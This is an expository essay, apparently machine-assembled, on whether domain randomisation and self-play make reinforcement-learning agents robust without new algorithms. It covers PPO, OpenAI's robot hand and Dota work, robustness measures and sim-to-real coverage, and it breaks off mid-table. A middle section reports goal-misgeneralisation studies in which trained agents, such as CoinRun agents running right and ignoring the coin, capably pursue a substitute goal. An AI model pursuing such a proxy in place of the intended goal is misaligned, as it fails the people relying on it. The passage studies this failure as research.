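# Domain randomisation and self-play as a route to robust reinforcement-learning agents without new algorithms

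## The argument, and the reinforcement learning it rests on

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score, and changes so that whatever scored well becomes more likely. Programs trained this way have beaten champions at Go and at video games, and have controlled robot hands. But a program that has mastered one set of conditions often fails when the conditions change, and researchers disagree about the remedy.

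One remedy, developed at the AI company OpenAI between 2017 and 2019, keeps the learning algorithm and changes the training. Engineers randomise the settings of the simulated world (domain randomisation), have the program play against copies of itself (self-play), and give it far more practice. If that is enough, computing power and careful simulation can produce robust behaviour without a better learning algorithm.

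### Agents, rewards and policies

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a teaching course called Spinning Up, sets out the standard vocabulary. The agent is the thing that learns, and the environment is the world it acts in. At each step the agent receives an observation, which may leave out much of the world's true state, and picks an action. The environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number indicating how good the new state is. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a game or an attempt to turn a block in a robot's palm. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Many systems also apply a discount factor slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

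The policy is the function that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Here it is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's internal numbers. The network usually gives a probability for each possible action and the agent draws from those probabilities, which is how it comes to try anything new. Training then aims at a single quantity,

J(π) = E[R(τ)],

where π is the policy, τ the full record of one episode, R(τ) the return from it, and E the average over everything left to chance: how the episode starts, how the environment reacts, which actions the agent happens to draw. The best policy is the one with the highest J.

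Most of the systems relevant here search for a good policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI released in 2017. PPO runs a batch of episodes with the current policy and estimates how much better or worse each action was than the policy's average choice in the same situation. It then makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, another chapter of the same course, explains that too large a step on limited data can make performance collapse. PPO therefore gives no further credit once an action's probability has changed by more than a set limit, usually between 10 and 30 per cent. It then runs a fresh batch and repeats. OpenAI made PPO its default because it is easy to use and performs well. However, the policy becomes less random as training goes on and favours rewards it has already found, so it can get stuck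 in mediocre behaviour.

PPO needs new experience after every update, so it needs a great deal of it. A simulator, a program that imitates the environment, can supply this experience on thousands of processors at once. In *Learning Dexterity*, a set of slides on OpenAI's robot work, Welinder (2018) estimated that game-playing systems had roughly 500 years of practice. No robot can practise for that long, so he turned to simulators.

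### Why training in one world is not enough

The average in J(π) is taken over a single simulated environment. Suppose a simulated table always has the same friction. One policy pushes a puck with exactly the force that suits this friction. Another nudges the puck slightly, sees how far it slides, and then pushes. Both get the puck to its target, and the first may score higher because it is faster. Training therefore doesn't favour the second policy, even though it is the only one that works on a table with different friction.

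In *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, a lecture at MIT in February 2018, Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, showed a real robot arm trying to push a hockey puck to a red dot using a policy trained in an ordinary simulator. It struggled even with basic movement because the physical arm differed systematically from the simulated one. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018) reports how many times in a row a humanlike robot hand could turn a block to a requested position before dropping it or running out of time. A policy trained in a simulator with fixed settings managed a median of 0 and a best of 6. With randomised settings, the median was 13 and the best trial reached the cap of 50.

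The opponents an agent faces can change, as can the physics of its environment. In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat the leading specialist 6–0 at the one-against-one version of Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five normally fight over a map. OpenAI then let visitors to a tournament attack the program by any means they liked. *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that over more than 1,000 games the visitors found three kinds of trick that worked. One, unlike anything the program had met in practice, was to lure the game's computer-controlled soldiers into a chase around the map until the program's own tower fell.

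### The five premises

The training distribution is the spread of conditions an agent meets while it learns, and the test distribution is the spread it meets when people evaluate or use it. The approach is to make the training distribution wide enough to contain the test distribution, then train the agent in the ordinary way.

1. Coverage. A simulator with randomised settings can include the test conditions.
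2. Single policy. Ordinary training on that simulator yields one policy that does well across all of them.
3. Opponents. Where the difficulty comes from other agents, self-play supplies it.
4. Compute. The remaining cost is experience, and that cost is affordable.
5. An available simulator. A fast simulator exists for the task, with a reward that a computer can check. People who make the argument usually leave this unsaid.

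Therefore robust agents need no new algorithm.

OpenAI reasoned, for the first premise, that a policy which copes with every variant of a simulation is more likely to cope with reality, since reality then looks like one more variant. The simulator need not be accurate, but somebody must have thought to vary the right things. When OpenAI trained a policy to turn a sphere in place of the block, the hand managed only a few successes in a row, and the team guessed that this was because it had not randomised anything related to rolling. In his MIT lecture, Sutskever said that systems that learn to adapt in this way assume that training and test tasks come from the same distribution, which he called a real limitation.

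Even if training covers the conditions the agent will meet, the argument still depends on its second premise, that a single network can handle all of them. A slippery block and a sticky one call for different movements, and the network has to produce both without being told which block it holds. OpenAI gave the network a memory so that it could work out the physics from what had just happened. Sutskever gives the same explanation of the puck experiment, in which the policy does not know the friction and has to find it out by trying things.

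The third premise concerns skilled opponents, which randomising friction cannot provide. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2018) used PPO to train pairs of simulated bodies in four simple contests, including sumo wrestling and a penalty shoot-out. The winner typically received 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000. For the first 10 to 15 per cent of training, the bodies also earned points for basics such as standing and moving, which the researchers phased out. The agents learned to tackle, duck and fool one another, although they were not rewarded specifically for any of these skills. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the opponents, which make the environment hard, and argue that an opponent of equal strength is always about hard enough to learn from. This applies only to tasks with an opponent, since an object such as a wooden block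 does not become harder to hold as the agent improves.

The fourth premise depends on how much training people are willing to do, and the first premise increases the amount needed. In the robot-hand project, learning to turn the block took about 3 years of simulated practice with fixed settings and about 100 years with everything randomised. But OpenAI simulated those 100 years in 50 hours, using 6,144 processor cores and 8 graphics chips. Whether a thirtyfold increase is practical depends on how fast the simulator runs, so the fourth premise depends on the fifth.

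OpenAI came close to stating the fifth premise in April 2019, when it conceded that existing algorithms need so much experience that they can be impractical outside a game or a simulation. The reward matters as much as the speed. A computer can easily check who won a game of Dota, but an agent that learns only from wins and losses gets very little guidance. When OpenAI trained its one-against-one program this way, training was about ten times slower and stalled at semi-professional level, below the version that also earned points for intermediate successes.

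### Where the argument came from

OpenAI's researchers made these points piecemeal, in posts, papers and talks, and the numbered argument is a reconstruction. They combined randomisation and self-play early, in the Dota project. OpenAI (2018) recalled that its first agent, in March 2017, beat the scripted programs but got confused against humans. The team then randomised the health, speed and starting level of the game's units during training, and the agent began to beat people. When a test player later found a way to beat it consistently, the team widened the randomisation, and he started to lose. At the time, the robotics group was using similar methods to transfer policies from simulators to physical machines.

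Two OpenAI posts from October 2017 cover the two halves of the argument. *Generalizing from simulation* describes the puck experiment, in which the team randomised ninety-five properties, from the mass of each part of the arm to the delay between actions. *Competitive Self Play* describes the wrestlers. Its most suggestive result was that a sumo agent stayed upright when researchers replaced its opponent with simulated gusts of wind, which it had never encountered, while agents that had only learned to walk fell over immediately. Practice against an opponent had therefore given the agent some resistance to physical disturbance too, although a single demonstration is weak evidence of how far this resistance extends.

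By 2018 Sutskever was presenting the two together. According to the abstract of his talk *Meta Learning and Self Play*, the first part covers meta-learning, which means training a system to learn a wide variety of tasks quickly, and includes moving robot policies out of simulation as one application. The second part covers self-play. In *Ilya Sutskever’s Talk Transcript at ScaledML 2018*, Sutskever (2018) explained that self-play is attractive because it turns computing into data, which is harder to get.

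OpenAI made the claim about algorithms in June of that year, when it announced OpenAI Five, a team of five networks for the full Dota game. It had trained them with a scaled-up PPO, although reinforcement-learning researchers, including its own, had generally believed that games this long would need fundamentally new methods, such as agents that plan in a hierarchy of large and small decisions. OpenAI concluded that "we haven't been giving today's algorithms enough credit", provided they have sufficient scale and a reasonable way of exploring. People tend to leave out that condition when they repeat the line. The evidence was also thinner than the line suggests, because OpenAI Five had at that point beaten amateurs and won some informal games against a semi-professional team, under restricted rules.

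Stronger evidence began to arrive in July 2018, when OpenAI reported that the robot hand had learned with the same algorithm and training code as the Dota team. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) confirms that both were trained with the same distributed system. In April 2019, after ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat the world champions. In *Dota 2 with large scale deep reinforcement learning*, Berner and colleagues credit the win to existing techniques run at scale. OpenAI wrote that it had expected to need sophisticated algorithmic ideas but found that it needed scale. The argument has since spread beyond the company. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues report capable simulated drivers trained through 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play without human data.

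### What "no new algorithms" means

Here, "without new algorithms" means that the learning rule, the procedure that turns a batch of experience into a change in the network, stays the same while the environments, the opponents and the amount of experience change. Under a stricter definition, almost any change to a training run could count as a new algorithm.

PPO tolerates these changes because it has no need to distinguish them from an ordinary environment. If the simulator draws its settings ξ at the start of each episode from a training distribution p, the quantity to maximise becomes

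J(π) = E over ξ drawn from p of E[R(τ) given ξ].

This is still an average return. The draw of ξ is one more random event before the first step, and the update runs exactly as before. An opponent can also be treated as part of the environment, though less exactly, because the opponent is learning too and so the environment keeps changing. Bansal and colleagues found that when agents always trained against the newest version of their opponent, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen older versions worked much better. By the definition above, this changes only the choice of opponents, and the learning rule stays the same.

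Other cases are less clear. For the robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube in 2019, OpenAI invented a procedure that widens the randomisation as the policy improves. The procedure is new and could fairly be called an algorithm, but it chooses environments and doesn't change the learning code. Irpan (2019), writing as an outsider, judged that much of the project was not new and that it steadily accumulated earlier improvements. He also noted that the project took two months to solve the cube in simulation, then more than two years to do it on a real hand.

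Hindsight Experience Replay is clearly a new algorithm, because it changes how an agent learns from experience. OpenAI's robotics team developed it after spending months failing to get conventional algorithms to pick up and place objects. The agent was rewarded only for complete success, which it almost never achieved. Hindsight Experience Replay treats whatever a failed attempt did achieve as if it had been the goal, and learns from that. The case does not refute the argument, because a defender could reply that the task lacked a usable reward and so failed the fifth premise, but it does show how much the argument depends on that premise.

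OpenAI invented PPO, which was barely a year old in 2018, and "no new algorithms" has only ever meant none beyond PPO. Engineers also adjusted the network's memory, the discount factor and the hand-made parts of the reward, none of which is part of the learning rule or among the things the argument proposes to change.

### Three rival views

Some researchers accept the learning rule and think that environments are the bottleneck. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) supports this view, naming the building of sufficiently diverse simulations as the project's biggest challenge. Others think that the training objective must change, because a good average can hide rare disasters. When a member of the MIT audience asked about this, Sutskever agreed that some applications can never tolerate mistakes, though he thought that average performance was good enough in a large share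 of cases. A third group thinks that agents need human data, especially if they are to deal with people. OpenAI leaned that way in August 2017, when it proposed to start on the five-player game by imitating 5.8 million recorded human matches, but the OpenAI Five it announced ten months later had learned from none of them.

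## What it means for a policy to be robust

The conclusion of the argument is that robust agents need no new algorithm, but "robust" has not yet been defined precisely. An agent that succeeds in 90 per cent of episodes might fail one time in ten under every condition, or it might always succeed under nine of ten conditions and always fail under the other. Whether these two agents are equally robust depends on how their scores across conditions are combined.

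### Average, worst case and regret

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of environments as one problem with a setting that stays fixed during an episode and may change between episodes, such as a friction value or the random seed from which a program builds a game level. As before, ξ stands for the setting and p for the distribution it is drawn from. Let V(π, ξ) be the expected return of policy π in environment ξ, and let Ξ be the set of environments that matter.

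The average return is the J(π) that PPO already maximises, which is the mean of V(π, ξ) over ξ drawn from p.

The worst-case return is the score in whichever environment suits the policy least:

W(π) = min over ξ in Ξ of V(π, ξ).

Regret compares the policy with the best that any policy could do in the same environment, and maximum regret takes the largest such shortfall:

G(π, ξ) = max over π′ of V(π′, ξ) − V(π, ξ),

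M(π) = max over ξ in Ξ of G(π, ξ).

A good policy has a high J, a high W and a low M. All three standards have counterparts in decision theory for choices where the odds are unknown. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) matches domain randomisation to Laplace's "principle of insufficient reason", which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to prefer one. It matches worst-case training to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, and regret to Leonard Savage's work.

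### An example with three policies

A hypothetical robot gripper has to lift objects with low, medium or high friction. Specialist policies, each built for one kind of object, could reach success rates of 80, 100 and 90 per cent respectively. The table gives the success rates of three general policies and the verdicts on them, in per cent or percentage points.

| | Low | Medium | High | Average, weights 10/80/10 | Average, equal weights | Worst case | Maximum regret |
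|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 80 | 100 | 90 | | | | |
| Policy A | 20 | 100 | 20 | **84** | 46.7 | 20 | 70 |
| Policy B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | **70** | 30 |
| Policy C | 55 | 88 | 70 | 82.9 | **71** | 55 | **25** |

Policy A is perfect on medium friction and poor elsewhere. If 80 per cent of training objects have medium friction, A has the highest average of the three policies, at 0.1 × 20 + 0.8 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 84. With equal weights, C has the highest average by a narrow margin. B has the best worst case because it never drops below 70. C has the lowest maximum regret because its shortfalls against the specialists are 25, 12 and 20 points, while B falls 30 points short on medium friction, where a specialist never fails.

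The two averages cover the same range of friction and differ only in their weights. Suppose low and high friction each get a share w of the training objects. Then A averages 100 − 160w and C averages 88 − 51w, while B stays at 70. A has the highest average until w reaches about 11 per cent, C from there to about 35 per cent, and B beyond that. Raising each share from 10 to 12 per cent would therefore put C ahead of A without widening the range.

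Domain randomisation optimises average performance across environment settings, so the weight given to each setting matters as well as the range. *Generalization through Diversity* (2023) defines domain randomisation as a uniform draw over settings, whatever the current policy is good or bad at. Equal weights are not neutral, because a uniform draw over friction differs from a uniform draw over the logarithm of friction, and neither is uniform over difficulty. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, by Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, shows this with a simulated racing car. Randomly generated tracks were of middling complexity and had few sharp turns. The generator could produce hard tracks resembling real circuits but seldom did, so a driver trained on random tracks got little practice at them.

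The other two standards ignore the weights, and each has a weakness. If the example included an object too slippery for any gripper to lift, every policy would have a worst case of 0, and the worst-case standard could not distinguish between them. Regret avoids this problem because every policy has zero regret on that object, but calculating regret requires knowing the best achievable score. Jiang and colleagues point out that this is impossible in general without an outside oracle, so they use estimates such as the highest score the agent has so far reached on that level. The comparison with specialists can also be unfair, because a policy that cannot see the friction has to spend time finding it out, and some of its regret may come from that.

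The regret standard differs from average return because it takes the maximum. Averaging regret over p would rank policies the same way as average return, because the best-achievable term is the same for every policy. Some training methods try to minimise maximum regret directly, and a later section compares them with random sampling.

### Unseen samples and unseen conditions

How far a score tells us anything about new situations depends on where those situations come from. Kirk and colleagues use the example of Procgen, a set of games whose levels a program generates from seeds. The usual test trains an agent on 200 levels of a game and then scores it on the full range of levels. The test levels are new to the agent, but the 200 training levels are a random sample of the same range. Researchers measure the loss with the generalisation gap,

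gap(π) = average return on training levels − average return on test levels.

A small gap between training and test scores is weak evidence of robustness on its own. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy acting at random does equally badly on both, so its gap is about zero. The section after next covers how many levels an agent needs before the gap closes.

Test conditions can also lie outside the support, the set of conditions that training could ever produce. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates interpolation, where test settings fall within the training range, from extrapolation, where they fall outside it. When several settings vary, an agent may have to do both at once, as with a familiar friction and an unfamiliar weight. The average J contains no term for environments outside the support, so training neither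 rewards nor punishes what the policy does there. The policy may still do well, as when OpenAI's sumo wrestler stayed upright in simulated wind, or it may do badly, as when visitors lured OpenAI's Dota program into a chase around the map. Kirk and colleagues observe that it is easy to construct problems where generalising to new conditions is impossible without some prior knowledge of them.

The coverage premise is the hypothesis that reality falls inside the support. In *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, a study of robot grasping, Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021) write it as p(ξ_real) > 0, where ξ_real is the real world. Under this hypothesis, they state that doing well in every simulated environment within the support is sufficient for a policy to succeed on the real robot.

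The condition requires a policy to do well in every environment in the support, but ordinary training only makes it do well on average. In the friction example, the 10/80/10 training weights include slippery objects, so a warehouse full of them is within the support. Policy A has the best average, yet it would drop four in five of those objects. The argument's first two premises can therefore seem to hold, because the test condition is in the support and the training score is high, while the robot still fails. The conclusion follows only if the second premise means that the policy does well throughout the support, which is a stronger claim than a high J.

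### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

A policy may stop acting competently in unfamiliar conditions. When Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, turned one agent's view of its world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define a different failure, goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent still acts capably in a new environment but scores badly because its behaviour fits a different reward from the one used in training. "Goal" here describes behaviour, and Shah and colleagues say their definition doesn't require the network to represent a goal or have a desire to pursue it.

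The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents perform on new levels. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. The reward was correct, since it came only from the coin. But in training, "get the coin" and "go right" always earned the same score, so varying the rest of the level could not teach the agents to distinguish the two goals.

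The agent might have been heading for the right-hand end because it had learned to run right, or because it was looking for the wall that the coin used to lie against. To test this, the team built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. PPO also trains a critic, a second output of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So the policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

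The remedy was to randomise the coin's position, and the team trained agents with different shares of levels in which this was done. A share of just 2 per cent made the agents far more likely to go for the coin at test time, and larger shares helped further.

Two other groups have since rerun the experiment. Shah and colleagues, at DeepMind, used a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, and averaged over 10 training runs with 1,000 test episodes each. Their agents failed in the same way, so the failure isn't specific to PPO. The agents earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that they collected coins only by accident on the way to the end. When the team scattered training coins over the last 20 per cent of the level, the agents learned to collect coins anywhere in it. This is a success outside the support, since those agents had never trained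 with a coin in the first four-fifths of a level. It seems that the training coins only had to break the link between the coin and the end, not cover every position.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the original training and tested on 50,000 levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a program that only moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50 per cent. They attributed the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that ignored it would, but it is unclear whether the agents were slightly attracted to the coin or just better at surviving.

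Armstrong and colleagues then tried a new algorithm, which is proprietary to their company, Aligned AI. It used unlabelled images from the changed levels to generate two rewards that would both explain the training data, and a human picked the right one. After further training in the changed levels, the agent got the coin 71.70 per cent of the time. This was a real improvement, but the method requires access to the new conditions in advance, and the company tested its own product.

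### How much variety is enough

The figure of 2 per cent is an encouraging sign that changing the training levels can fix such failures, but it does not carry over to other tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a threshold should exist. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and a fraction α of the training levels can distinguish the true goal from a substitute. A policy that is perfect on all other levels and scores 0 on these loses at most α from its average. Training never finds the exact optimum, so suppose it stops within ε of the best average. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that follows the substitute everywhere can count as fully trained. Their theorem shows only that this can happen. Which acceptable policy training finds depends on what the network learns most easily.

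They then trained agents with domain randomisation and PPO in three small grid worlds, varying α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. In the first, a mouse looked for cheese that usually lay in the top left corner of a maze. In the second, the mouse had to collect keys and use them to open chests. In both, the agents behaved as intended only once about 10 per cent of the levels were revealing. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1 per cent was enough. Much longer training in the third world lowered the threshold only slightly, so more compute was a poor substitute there for weighting the levels better.

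The width of the variation matters too. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the team scattered the training cheese over larger and larger regions around the corner, agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This is less encouraging than the DeepMind result with coins in the last fifth of the level, and nobody has a rule that predicts which result a new task will resemble.

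It is also hard to guess which substitute an agent will adopt. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it followed colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually matters more than colour. They trained 108 agents with PPO to reach coloured shapes in small mazes and tested each on 276 pairings of objects. By giving every object a single score for each agent, they could predict which object the agent would favour in about 90 per cent of held-out pairings.

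Most of those agents had trained on one target and then on another, and they were still drawn to features of the first target after the second stage. Reversing the order of the stages could change their final preferences considerably. Two agents that finish training on the same task can behave differently elsewhere because they started on different ones. These are toy mazes, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that the training distribution alone determines an agent's behaviour.

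Goal misgeneralisation is evidence both for and against the argument. Moving some of the coins fixed the failure without changing the learning rule, as the argument recommends, but someone first had to notice that the coin never moved. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the designer can generate levels that reveal such failures and can reward the agent correctly in them, but neither is certain outside a game.

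### What a high average leaves open

The argument therefore supports, at most, average-case robustness within the training distribution. Given coverage and enough practice, ordinary training can produce a policy with a high average return under the distribution its designers chose, and a similar average on fresh samples from it. The policy sometimes also behaves well outside the support. A worst-case guarantee would need a further argument, because a policy can do badly where p is small and still have a high average return.

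A short calculation shows how much it tolerates. Let J be the average success rate, between 0 and 1, and let q be the probability that training gives to one particular condition. The failures under that condition cannot exceed all the failures there are, so

failure rate under the condition ≤ (1 − J) / q.

A policy with an average success rate of 99 per cent may still fail up to one time in five under a condition that makes up 5 per cent of training, and every time under a condition that makes up 1 per cent. Learning to handle a condition that occurs once in a thousand episodes can raise the average by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so PPO gets very little signal for learning it.

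Designers can raise q for dangerous conditions, or attach a heavy penalty to the worst outcomes, without changing the learning rule. This is probably the best practical advice to draw from the friction example. These measures work for dangers that designers have already identified, but ordinary testing is a poor way to discover the others. If a fatal condition occurs on average once in 10,000 episodes, a test of 1,000 episodes drawn from the same distribution will miss it about nine times in ten.

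## Domain randomisation and the conditions it has to cover

Giving a dangerous condition more weight in training helps only if the simulator can produce it, as the coverage premise assumes. Engineers use domain randomisation to choose which conditions the simulator produces.

### The procedure

In its plain form the method has five steps.

1. Choose the settings to vary and write them as a list of numbers, ξ = (ξ₁, …, ξ_d). One might be the friction between a finger and a block, another the delay before a motor responds.
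2. Give each setting a range and a distribution over that range. Together these make up the training distribution p.
3. At the start of each episode, draw ξ from p and keep it until the episode ends.
4. Train one policy on the pooled experience from all the episodes, without showing it ξ.
5. Copy the finished policy to the real machine and do no further training there. This is zero-shot transfer.

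Some teams redraw the settings more than once per episode. Leibovich and colleagues treat the frequency as a hyperparameter, but when they test a policy in simulation they keep ξ fixed throughout the episode, since real friction doesn't change halfway through a grasp.

The ranges used for OpenAI's 2018 robot hand are an example of step 2. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* lists the ranges for physical parameters as multiples of the simulator's standard values, many of which the team had calibrated against the real hand.

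| Kind | Setting | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Size of the object | 95 to 105% |
| Physics | Mass of the object and of the hand's parts | 50 to 150% |
| Physics | Surface friction | 70 to 130% |
| Physics | Damping (a joint's resistance to motion) | 30 to 300% |
| Physics | Gravity | normal, standard deviation 0.4 m/s² in each direction |
| Delay | Response of each motor | half the motors, on average, act about 80 milliseconds late |
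| Sensor noise | Object's position | an error of about 5 mm lasting all episode, plus a fresh one of about 1 mm at each step |
| Sensor noise | Fingertip markers | a marker vanishes for a second, about once every five seconds |
| Appearance | Cameras | moved by up to 1.5 mm, turned by up to 3 degrees |
| Appearance | Colours | any colour for the hand, within 1% of the measured hue for the block |

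The block's size, which is easy to measure, varied by only 5 per cent either way, whereas damping, which is hard to measure, varied over a tenfold range.

Randomising the appearance of simulated images can make a vision network usable on real photographs, with a small loss of accuracy in simulation. For its 2019 Rubik's cube project, OpenAI trained a separate network on simulated images to estimate the cube's position and orientation. Without randomised images, the network's orientation error was about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real photographs, which is about as bad as guessing at random. With them, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real photographs.

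Appearance also differs from physics in that a policy should respond to friction but ignore the colour of the table. Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, use this difference to explain why randomised images can work even when they look nothing like reality. If the table's colour changes between episodes while the task stays the same, that colour stops predicting reward and the policy learns to disregard it. The training colours need not include the real table's colour, but they must vary without altering the task. Repainting a red target that the robot is supposed to reach, for example, would contradict the reward. Scattering the coins in CoinRun worked similarly.

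So training need not strictly cover the real values of things a policy should ignore. Mozifian and colleagues extend this claim to physics, suggesting that even an extreme friction value never found in reality can help, but their experiments changed only what the camera saw. A policy can't deal with friction by ignoring it, so covering the real value probably matters more there. Mozifian and colleagues also found that an extra term in the training objective, which pushes the network to treat differently coloured scenes alike, gave better transfer than randomisation alone, including on a real arm reaching for a target. That term changes the learning algorithm, so the finding counts somewhat against the argument that robustness needs no new algorithms, though the real-robot evidence comes from a single simple task.

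### What the coverage condition requires

Where settings take separate values, the coverage premise is the condition p(ξ_real) > 0 from the previous section. Friction and mass vary continuously, and any one exact value then has probability zero, so Leibovich and colleagues give a second version. There must be a region N around the real settings within which no policy's performance changes much, and training must land in that region with positive probability:

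∫ over N of p(ξ) dξ > 0.

A training distribution can easily include the real settings in its support without ever sampling near them. OpenAI drew gravity from a normal distribution, which gives every value a nonzero density, so the Moon's gravity was technically inside the support. But it was about 20 standard deviations from the mean, and no training run would ever draw it. In practice, the useful question is how often training samples settings close to the real ones.

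The ranges must also contain the true values of all the settings, not just most of them. OpenAI's puck experiment randomised 95 properties. If an engineer were 99 per cent sure of each range, and the errors were independent, the chance that all 95 ranges contained the true value would be 0.99⁹⁵, or about 38 per cent. Many settings matter so little that a wrong range does no harm, which is presumably why the method works as often as it does.

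*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) works out what coverage guarantees when it holds. It defines the sim-to-real gap as the regret from the previous section calculated for the real world, G(π, ξ_real), and *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) uses the same definition. Most experiments instead report the drop in score between simulator and robot, which is easier to measure. OpenAI's hand managed a median of 50 rotations in simulation and 13 in reality, but its sim-to-real gap is unknown because nobody knows how many rotations the best possible policy would have managed on that hand.

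Chen and colleagues consider the policy with the highest average return when every simulator in the set is equally likely. In an episode of H steps, the gap between its return and that of a policy specialised to the simulator it is in can be at most H. They prove that this gap grows no faster than about √H if the set of simulators is finite, or infinite but smooth enough. If the set is finite and every two simulators differ clearly somewhere, the bound improves to about (log H)³. Under the √H bound, making an episode a hundred times as long cuts the permitted loss per step to about a tenth. Intuitively, a policy with memory spends its first steps identifying its simulator, then acts almost as well as a specialist.

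The guarantee also assumes that training finds the best average policy, which PPO does not promise, and that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps on average. Without the second assumption, Chen and colleagues construct a case in which the gap grows in proportion to H, so randomisation achieves almost nothing. An arm that reaches for the wrong place can move back, but once a hand drops its block, the trial is over. The theorem is therefore least reassuring for tasks like OpenAI's, where the policy can drop the block while it is still finding out how the block behaves. OpenAI did see the hand drop objects shortly after the start of a trial, and suggested that the policy had misjudged some aspect of its environment.

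### Uncertain settings and missing effects

Chen and colleagues assume that one setting of the simulator matches the real world exactly. This is never true for a robot. OpenAI's simulated hand applied force directly to its joints and made rigid contacts, while the real hand pulls on tendons and has fingertips that deform. OpenAI described effects like these as difficult or impossible to model in that type of simulator.

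Engineers who don't know a friction value can widen its range until they are confident that it includes the true value, but if the simulator has no tendons, randomising its existing settings won't add them.

OpenAI's team added crude versions of some missing effects to the simulation, such as slack in the tendons, motor delays and vanishing markers, and then randomised them. To account for the remaining effects, they pushed the simulated block at random. In each episode they drew a probability between 0.1 and 10 per cent, and at every step they applied a push of random strength and direction with that probability.

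The team also reduced what the simulator had to cover. The real hand has touch sensors in its fingertips that measure fluid pressure, so they respond to air pressure and temperature as well as contact. The team left them out of the policy's observations because it could not simulate them well. It also adjusted the physical setup. When the policy relied on cameras, putting a white background behind the hand and wiping the block with a cloth between trials helped.

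To see which of these measures mattered, OpenAI trained policies with one group of randomisations left out and gave each ten trials on the real hand. The fully randomised policy had a median of 13 rotations, with single trials ranging from 1 to 50. The median fell to 2 without randomised physics, and also to 2 without the added effects (the delays, slack, lost markers and pushes). Leaving out sensor noise lowered it only to 8.5, because the motion-tracking system was very accurate. When cameras located the block instead, leaving out sensor noise cut the median from 11.5 to 3.5. With so wide a spread, ten trials are too few to establish small differences, but the fall from 13 to 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

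Randomisation, even random pushes on a block, can make up for tendons missing from the simulator because the policy never observes tendons or friction, only positions and how they change after it acts. For transfer to work, some simulated settings have to produce roughly the same movements as the real robot in the situations the policy gets into, but the causes of those movements can differ. For example, a finger on a slack tendon starts late and falls short, and so does a simulated finger with a delayed, weak motor, so a policy that corrects for one will correct for the other. Random pushes probably help less directly, by rewarding policies that keep checking where the block is and penalising those that rely on it staying where they put it.

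Domain randomisation has limits. The edge of an object sometimes caught in a screw hole in the real hand, and the hand got stuck. The simulated hand had no screw holes, and varying friction, mass and delay or adding brief pushes in random directions can't reproduce an edge being held in one particular place.

Domain randomisation reduced the need for an accurate simulator but did not remove it. Before the Rubik's cube project, OpenAI gave the real and simulated hands the same commands and found visible differences in how their joints moved. The team added simulated tendons and pulleys to the fingers and recalibrated the model, and performance improved significantly.

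### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

If coverage were the only concern, engineers would make every range enormous. A small hypothetical example shows why they don't.

A robot has to carry a cup, and the cup slips if the robot moves faster than some limit c, which depends on friction. The robot cannot measure c and gets one attempt. It scores its speed v if the cup stays in place and 0 if it slips. The engineers' best guess is c = 1, and they draw c evenly from the range 1 − w to 1 + w. For a speed inside the range, the average score is

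v × (1 + w − v) / 2w.

The best speed is 1 − w, the slow end of the range, if w is at most a third, and (1 + w)/2 if w is larger.

| Half-width of range, w | Best speed | Cups dropped in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0% | 0.80 |
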